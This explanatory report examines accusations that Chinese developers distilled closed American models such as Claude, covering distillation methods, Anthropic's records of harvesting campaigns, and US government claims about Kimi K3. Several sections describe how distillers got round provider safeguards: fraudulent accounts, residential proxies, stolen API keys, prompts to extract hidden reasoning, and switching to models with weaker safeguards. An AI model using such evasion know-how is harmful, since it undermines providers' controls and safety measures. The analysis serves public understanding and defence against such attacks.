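# Were Foreign AI Models Trained on Closed American Ones, and How Could Anyone Check?

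## What does it mean to train one AI model on another's outputs?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers have used it for more than a decade to turn large models into small ones that cost less to run. Since early 2025, the United States and China have also been in dispute over it. American companies and officials say that Chinese developers distilled closed models, whose inner workings are private and which outsiders can use only through an app or a programming interface. Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models. Their owners forbid competitors to train on their outputs, so the accusation is of unauthorised distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls an attack. China's government rejects the accusation.

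### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a rare one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training means adjusting those numbers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download and run it.

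The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but doesn't consistently respond to questions by answering them. Post-training teaches it to do so, mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests if the answer is computer code, but it has to be a person or another model if the answer is an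 essay.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with models that classify images and sounds, and started from the idea that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. A good image model gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot. The label "car" doesn't include this information, so they trained the student to match all the teacher's probabilities.

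The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, which leaves the informative remainder too small to affect training. Their remedy was a setting called temperature, $T$. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and then converts the scores to probabilities:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take three classes with scores of 5, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.6%. At $T=4$ they are about 57%, 27% and 16%, in the same order but with the lesser candidates now large enough to learn from. Write $p_i(T)$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q_i(T)$ for the student's, and $c$ for the correct class. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is then

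$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c(1)\big)$$

The left-hand term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The right-hand term rewards the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when its weight $\lambda$ was small. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the softened probabilities by a factor of $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance.

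On a standard test of handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when they trained it in the ordinary way, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to underestimate the probability of a 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities that the large network had given to "3" for images of other digits.

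This form needs the teacher's full probabilities, and a closed model's customers do not get them. Some interfaces return figures for a few leading candidates at each step; most users receive only text. The form of distillation open to an outsider is therefore usually the one that Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. For a source sentence $s$ and the teacher's translation $\hat{y}$, the loss is simply

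$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the student's probability of producing exactly that translation. It looks like a crude substitute. In their German-to-English measurements the single translation they kept accounted, on average, for 1.3% of the teacher's probability, with the rest spread over countless alternatives. It worked anyway. From English to German, students that learned from finished translations did better than students that matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Researchers now speak of soft distillation (on probabilities) and hard distillation (on finished text), as *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the translation work, explains. The dispute over closed models is almost entirely about the hard kind.

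### From a coding question to a training example

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better Python. It runs a script that asks a closed model to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. The closed model replies with a little reasoning (repeated numbers should count once, so remove duplicates before sorting), followed by a few lines of code. One request and its response make up an exchange, and companies measure suspected harvesting by the number of exchanges.

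The developer can check the reply without reading it. A test program runs the function on the list 4, 9, 9, 1 and checks that it returns 4. A solution that sorts without removing duplicates returns 9, so the program discards it. The program saves each reply that passes in a file, alongside its question. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes this procedure as sending queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$ to the teacher, receiving responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and using the pairs $(q_i, r_i)$ as the training set.

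In supervised fine-tuning, the student gets the question and has to predict the teacher's reply one token at a time. At the point where the reply removes the duplicates, the student might give the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, which adds $-\ln 0.10 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. Training shifts the weights a little to make that token more likely. After some passes, its probability might be 60%, which adds about 0.5. Over many thousands of such questions, the student learns the particular answers and also picks up habits such as asking whether duplicates matter.

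Public datasets of this kind are common. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys some that are built from maths and coding problems. Each problem comes with at least one checked solution from the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, including its reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The datasets can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Traces are valuable training material because they show the method as well as the result, so closed-model companies often hide or summarise them. A distiller can try to get around that by asking the teacher model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Anthropic says it has caught such prompts.

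### Teachers that grade, sort and set problems

A strong model can also help train a weaker one without supplying answers to copy. In reinforcement learning, it can act as the grader. The developer gives it a checklist, the weaker model writes an answer, and the stronger model's score becomes the reward. Anthropic says DeepSeek used its models for this kind of grading. The stronger model can also write the problems, which helps because reinforcement learning uses tens of thousands of distinct tasks and people are slow and expensive at inventing them. It can also clean data, for example by rating scraped web pages so that the developer keeps only the clear and accurate ones.

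Grading and cleaning pass on the teacher's judgement but little or none of its prose. A student trained this way may not sound like its teacher at all, so its style may not be enough to identify the teacher.

### Ordinary practice, and a current example

Distillation is not disreputable in itself. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, gave the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She added that academics routinely distil commercial models for research, and that the industry largely accepts this so long as they are not building a rival product. Even the US security agencies' advisory against Chinese distillation calls the technique "legitimate and useful" in AI research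 (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). The companies object when a competitor distils their models in violation of the terms of service.

American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. The company pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on text from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By the company's account, that step used a small fraction of the computing, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning with more than 30 million practice attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed the text from other models in the final training phase, while Tom's Hardware's *US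 frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) described it as early training data. Both descriptions are fair, because the fine-tuning was the first step of post-training, which was the last phase.

Thinking Machines disclosed all this, and the teacher it named is a model anyone can download. But Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. If the accusation is right, and if Claude's outputs were used to train Kimi K2.5, then Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly, whether or not Thinking Machines intended it.

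### Contamination and stolen weights

A model can also absorb another model's text by accident, which is called contamination. People paste chatbot answers into forums, blogs and code repositories, and developers then scrape those pages for pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case of this. It says that DeepSeek built R1's base model from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It also says that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI outputs during the "cooldown", the final stretch of pretraining. These are the developer's own claims about the base model, and they don't establish what went into post-training, where distillation is most useful.

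Some cases are hard to classify as either accidental or deliberate. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held with closed models through legitimate accounts. A developer that trains on these logs knows it is using the closed model's outputs, but it may never have sent that model a request.

Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation. A thief who copies the weights file, which Toner says is probably several terabytes for a leading model, has the model itself, with all its abilities, and can run or modify it at will. A distiller gets only text, and still needs a base model, chips, engineers and the rest of a training programme. The result is a new model with its own weights that resembles the teacher in some respects and falls short of it in others.

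### Why people care

The most obvious concern is that a rival can acquire an ability that a company spent heavily to develop, and can do so, as Anthropic puts it, in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons, and that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips by giving Chinese developers another way to catch up. Anthropic has an interest in making these arguments because it competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported the controls. OpenAI has objected on grounds of fair competition, telling US lawmakers that China should not advance by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The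 usual reply, which Tom's Hardware repeats, is that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves trained on pirated books and scraped articles.

Copying a teacher's answers to coding questions does not teach a student when to refuse, so a distiller that does no safety training of its own will probably release a model with weaker safeguards. But the distiller can choose to do that training. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scored 78% on a test of refusing requests about weapons and violence, compared with 54% for Kimi K2.5, one of Inkling's teachers.

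### What an accuser has to prove

The claim that a particular model owes its abilities to a closed one has four parts, and each calls for its own evidence.

- Access: the developer, or someone acting for it, reached the closed model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the alleged route there is a proxy service, a reseller that passes customers' requests through accounts that hide who is asking. The accuser has to connect those accounts to a company.
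- Collection: the developer gathered outputs in a quantity and form suited to training, and kept them. Programmers who use a closed model for their daily work also generate a great many coding exchanges, and developers query rivals' models simply to compare them with their own.
- Use: those outputs went into the training of a named model, as text to imitate or in one of the supporting roles such as grading.
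- Effect: the model is better at something than it would have been otherwise.

A closed model's owner can see much of the first two in its own records, but it cannot see use, which happens on the developer's machines. Evidence of use does not prove access, because the developer could have obtained the same text from contaminated web pages, purchased logs or an intermediate model like Kimi K2.5.

The effect of borrowed data is even harder to determine, because it requires a comparison with the same model trained without that data, which nobody built. The amount of borrowed data is a poor guide. Inkling's fine-tuning on other models' text used little computing, but all the later reinforcement learning started from it, and its contribution to the final result could be much larger or much smaller than its share of the computing. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation clearly gives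 Chinese developers as a group some boost, that public information does not show how big, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept pace.

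## What do the AI companies' own records show?

Every request to a closed model passes through its owner's computers, so the owner can record the text, the account that sent it, the network connection and the means of payment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used such records to describe campaigns to harvest their models' outputs. None has published the records, so outsiders have only the companies' summaries.

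### From suspicion to counted exchanges

OpenAI was the first of these companies to raise a concern. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", as Bass and Ghaffary reported in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had already blocked some accounts in autumn 2024 because of a possible link to DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

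By April 2025 the claim had become firmer. An OpenAI executive told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around protections on OpenAI's models to obtain the models' reasoning, CyberScoop reported. Industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models.

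OpenAI told the same committee on 12 February 2026 that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, and it again linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages on networks of unauthorised resellers, and on Chinese developers moving from only collecting reasoning traces to longer processes that also generate and clean synthetic data. These passages give no amounts. Google published a report on the same day about a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly does not name a company behind that campaign.

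Anthropic has given far more detail. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June about Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. In September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese developers. The table lists the accusations that included a count. In "agentic" tasks, a model works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

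| Developer accused | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | not stated | over 150,000 | share of about 24,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | not stated | over 3.4 million | hundreds | agentic tasks, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | not stated | over 13 million | share of about 24,000 | agentic coding, tool use |
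| Unnamed | Google, February 2026 | not stated | over 100,000 prompts | not stated | reasoning in languages other than English |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | not specified |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest day | reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces |
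| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not stated | reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | reasoning traces, data cleaning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | training data from its own users' sessions |

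Total exchanges are not a fair way to rank the companies because the periods differ too much in length. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are nearly twice DeepSeek's 12.1 million, but Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day over three months, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day.

The two Alibaba figures also overlap in time and are hard to reconcile. If the June letter included all of Alibaba's traffic up to the end of its period, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came later. Anthropic puts the busiest day at nearly 3 million exchanges, so 122 million would take more than 40 days. Either the letter's period ended before about 20 June, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some traffic that it had missed or assigned elsewhere. The second would be unsurprising, but it would mean that these totals can change substantially during an investigation.

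The number of exchanges measures how heavily somebody used Claude, and the resulting training dataset may be much smaller. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so a single task can account for dozens of exchanges. Exchanges are also used to clean data. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, and says that most of them were for cleaning. This fits the view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation uses many of a model's tokens to refine existing data into a few good ones.

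### How a company ties an account to a developer

Anthropic says it combines several kinds of evidence to attribute campaigns to particular developers "with high confidence". It has not published an error rate for these attributions, so readers have to judge their reliability by how strongly each kind of evidence supports them.

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. If hundreds of accounts under different names connect from addresses registered to one company, someone there is probably running them. But Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections, and most of the accounts in the network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Such an address identifies only the last relay the traffic passed through. To trace it further back, an investigator needs a mistake by the operator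 or another kind of evidence.

Request metadata is the information sent with a request besides its text, such as a username or the version of the software that sent it. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the most direct evidence of access Anthropic has described, because it links requests to people with known employers. It doesn't show whether those people were collecting training data or using Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic has not said which details matched, or how many of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from matching accounts.

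Most of the accounts in a campaign probably don't carry an employee's name, but payment details and timing can link them to one another. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, much as a computer system would to spread a heavy load across them. If investigators can identify the employee behind one account in such a cluster, that may be enough to attribute the whole cluster.

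That step goes wrong if the cluster belongs to a reseller with many customers, and Anthropic's own findings show that this could easily happen. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Elsewhere in the September report, Anthropic describes a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. A sound count therefore has to assign each request separately. Anthropic has not explained how it divides up a shared account's traffic.

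Repeated prompts are better evidence of purpose. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to copy one of the model's skills. But commercial software also sends the same instructions repeatedly. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to impersonate people on dating apps. The studio bought access through Chinese resellers, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks under the studio's standing instructions. Anthropic does not class this traffic as distillation, even though it was heavy, repetitive, deceptive and from China. Only the content of the requests separates the two cases, because thousands of graded answers to reasoning problems are useful to a developer training a model but not to a dating app.

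Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A team gathering training data would want outputs from the strongest model available, but a reseller whose customers ask for the newest model would switch just as fast, and so would any software company that keeps its product up to date. Anthropic also says that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, and that it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. These coincidences would be weak evidence by themselves, but they count for more once other evidence has led to the same company.

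Finally, Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors behaving in the same way on their platforms. This is valuable evidence if the partners reached their conclusions independently. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and a partner that searches its logs for those indicators will find actors Anthropic already suspected. How much the partners' reports add depends on who identified the accounts first, which the companies have not said.

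The counts for a developer could be too high if the companies wrongly assigned requests to it, or too low if they missed some. Toner told the Senate that American companies' monitoring for misuse of all kinds has had mixed success.

### Resellers, bought transcripts and forwarded customers

The accused developers have mostly reached Claude indirectly, by Anthropic's account, and each indirect route weakens the records in a different way.

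The most common method is the proxy service, known in the trade as a "transfer station". Its operators open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, in which case the AI company's records lead to the victim of the theft. The networks now control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Banning individual accounts achieves little against operations of this size. Anthropic says that when it closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

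According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company that conceals the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the service to harvest its customers' exchanges. The range of models is weak evidence for that, because Chinese models are easier to buy in China than the American ones, and a reseller seeking profit might well offer only the models that are harder to get. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic has not named the shell company, and nobody outside can check the link.

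Bought transcripts are even harder to trace. The seller may be an app or routing service that has kept copies of its customers' conversations. (A routing service passes requests to whichever model the customer chooses.) Anthropic's records contain the original exchange but not the sale. Anthropic nevertheless says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors.

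Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows about the purchases, but it may have learned of them through SenseTime's other uses of Claude. It found that SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor training runs. An engineer who asks Claude for help with a training program usually has to show it the program, and perhaps the names of the data files too. If that is how Anthropic learned of the purchases, its records cover some work on the accused developer's own machines, which they normally wouldn't. The same may be true of Alibaba, which Anthropic says used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models.

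Anthropic alleges that some developers forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. It says that Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days, most of them to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more powerful model lines, and displayed the replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek allegedly picked out customers who were using outside coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests. Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data, but it found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to customers.

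The forwarded requests gave Anthropic unusual evidence because they contained material that people had meant for other companies' models. One user, probably connected to China's army, submitted surveillance records that he or she believed were going to Kimi. Another request, meant for DeepSeek, exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These requests would be hard to explain as ordinary use of Claude, since few people in those jobs would knowingly send such material to an American company.

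Someone other than the developer could in principle have forwarded the requests. Many of them came through third-party routing services, and a dishonest service could tell customers they were using DeepSeek while giving them answers from Claude. Claude Opus costs much more to run, so a service would seldom have a reason to do this unless it was paying with stolen credentials. Anthropic says the developers themselves were responsible but has not explained how it ruled out anyone else.

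A company might also forward requests to a better model for reasons other than training. If it cannot keep up with demand, or its own model does badly on certain tasks, it could pass off the better model's answers as its own to keep customers happy. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training, which is consistent with both motives. Anthropic's reading of Xiaomi's behaviour is more speculative. Xiaomi offered a free trial of a new model and extended it, and most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect developers' sessions, but free trials are also a normal way to launch a product.

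### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

These records bear most directly on access, one of the four links in the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both name DeepSeek and describe resellers, and Anthropic's account includes employees' details, forwarded customer data and exact figures that a court could compare with the logs. Anthropic may have attributed some of the traffic to the wrong developer, but it is much less likely to be wrong about the whole pattern.

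The evidence that developers collected Claude's answers is good for some developers and weaker for others. A provider knows which answers it sent, but it can't normally see whether the recipient kept them. Zhipu is an exception, because it sent Claude's earlier reasoning back to Claude for cleaning and so must have stored it. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days. Several developers also tried to obtain reasoning that Claude normally hides or summarises, and some of those attempts worked. For MiniMax's proxy service, by contrast, Anthropic infers from the nature of the business that answers were collected.

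Anthropic's wording about use in training varies by company. It states as fact that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. It says that Zhipu "likely used" Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline. It describes DeepSeek's forwarding of customers' exchanges and says the purpose was training, but doesn't name a resulting model. Perhaps Anthropic has seen Alibaba's training code and not Zhipu's. It has published nothing that connects a particular batch of exchanges to a particular training run, so readers have to take even its claim about Qwen on trust.

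The records cannot show how much, if at all, these campaigns improved the foreign models. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but those experiments do not measure what Alibaba gained.

Anthropic's commercial and policy interests are a reason for someone else to examine the logs. It sent the Alibaba letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee shortly before a hearing on AI. US security agencies have backed the general charge in a joint advisory, but their agreement can't replace the logs. The accusers' own conduct has also hurt their standing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which weakens a complaint about fairness but doesn't affect whether Alibaba sent 151 million requests. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese developers'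 behaviour differed from theirs and got no response before publication.

The accused developers have done little to test the evidence in public. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, did not respond to Bloomberg in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and OpenAI investigate whether DeepSeek illicitly obtained data from ChatGPT*. A year later, they did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, The News reported in *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's accusations in October 2026. A company may keep quiet on legal advice or because it sees nothing to gain, so silence is not an admission. But it leaves the specific numbers undisputed by anyone with access to the accused developers' records.

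### The October safeguards

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the estimate to "early evidence". According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the estimate measures reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer. Distillers' harvest of ordinary answers and finished code, which are also useful for training, could therefore have fallen by less.

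The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three defences. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts. It blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, bans and, since 24 September, charges for some blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. If so, the policy costs it money, which is some evidence that it believes what it says about who these customers are.

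Anthropic says the classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning it would block at most about one legitimate request in a thousand. On a service with many millions of requests a day, that could still be thousands of wrongful blocks. Naming the company behind the requests is a separate judgement based on different evidence, so the rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic names the wrong one.

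A classifier with a low false-positive rate can still miss a lot of extraction, and Anthropic can only measure the extraction it detects. If a distiller found a way past the classifier, the measured total would fall. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic concedes that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and that distillers divide their traffic among its own service, cloud platforms and other AI companies. For example, Anthropic says that when the safeguards on Fable, its top public model, got in the way of collecting cybersecurity data, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

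## What has the US government alleged, and how well does it stand up?

The US government made its accusations during 2026 in a White House memorandum and a State Department cable in April, a statement about one Chinese model in July, and an advisory from its security agencies in September. The later ones contain names and dates, some of which outsiders can check against the public record.

### The April memorandum and cable

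On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models. He did not describe the information or, as Defense One (2026) noted, name any companies. He conceded that the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the American ones, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

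Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International. This claim is harder to accept as worded, because a distilled model has its own weights and so contains no American safeguards to strip out.

The State Department sent its cable the next day, instructing American diplomats to raise the matter around the world. Reuters saw the cable and reported its contents (Satter, 2026). Its stated purpose was to warn about the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" by the US government. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February. The government may have had its own evidence against them by April, but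 nothing reported from either document shows that it was doing more than repeating what the AI companies had told it.

### Kimi K3 and the fifteen-day objection

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). (Front-end code is the part of a website or app that its users see.)

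On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that he accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He gave no evidence in the passages that these outlets quoted.

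The obvious objection is that Moonshot had very little time. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public could use it for about three days in June and another fifteen days before K3's launch.

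Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reported that several AI experts called the charge "political" or "reckless". Some argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output, but that legal point doesn't bear on whether Moonshot used Fable.

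Xian is right that nobody could pretrain a model of K3's size and have it ready for sale in fifteen days. But Kratsios didn't claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 months earlier and added text from Fable in a late round of fine-tuning, which takes much less time than pretraining.

A rough calculation shows how much less. Suppose Moonshot sent Fable 250,000 requests a day for a week, which is about the daily average Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for Claude as a whole. That would produce 1.75 million exchanges, or 3.5 billion tokens if each had 2,000. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. If every one of K3's weights took part, a single pass through the data would need

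$$6 \times (2.8\times10^{12}) \times (3.5\times10^{9}) \approx 5.9\times10^{22}\ \text{operations.}$$

A thousand modern AI chips, each performing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would finish in about 41 hours. The actual time would probably be much shorter, because models this large usually activate only a small share of their weights for each token. Moonshot would still have had about a week to test the result.

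So the timing doesn't rule out the allegation against Moonshot, but it does limit what Fable could have contributed. Fifteen days left little time for further reinforcement learning, and a company has good reason not to change its main product much just before launch. A small late addition is feasible, but it is hard to see how Fable could have been responsible for most of K3's ability.

A pseudonymous commentator, ChrisGPT, said K3 was already in internal evaluation by April or May, according to NDTV. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, it rules out Fable as a source for K3's pretraining but not for the late fine-tuning described above.

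Moonshot might also have obtained Fable's answers before 9 June. AI companies often let selected customers try a model before its release, and one of those customers could have passed the answers to Moonshot. That would fully resolve the timing objection, but nobody has published evidence that it happened.

It is more plausible that K3 learned something from older Claude models. Moonshot had at least a year to collect their answers, and Anthropic had accused it of doing so months before Fable existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and put it four to six months or more behind the best closed models. If K3 was trained partly on Claude Opus rather than Fable, it would fit that description, but Kratsios's statement about Fable would still be wrong.

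Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the dates and number of the Fable requests it attributes to Moonshot. Sarah Heck, who works on public policy at Anthropic, responded to Kratsios's accusation by saying that Chinese theft of American models "creates serious national security risks". In the remark Reuters quoted, she didn't confirm that Moonshot had taken anything from Fable.

### China's reply

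Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, so Xian's post is the closest thing to a company reply. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Five days later, China's Ministry of Commerce published *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the government's first direct answer to the K3 accusation. The Georgetown centre that Toner runs translated it into English.

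The ministry's spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. That is a fair complaint about what Washington had published by then, but the spokesperson did not deny that Moonshot had used Fable or that Chinese developers had trained on Claude's answers.

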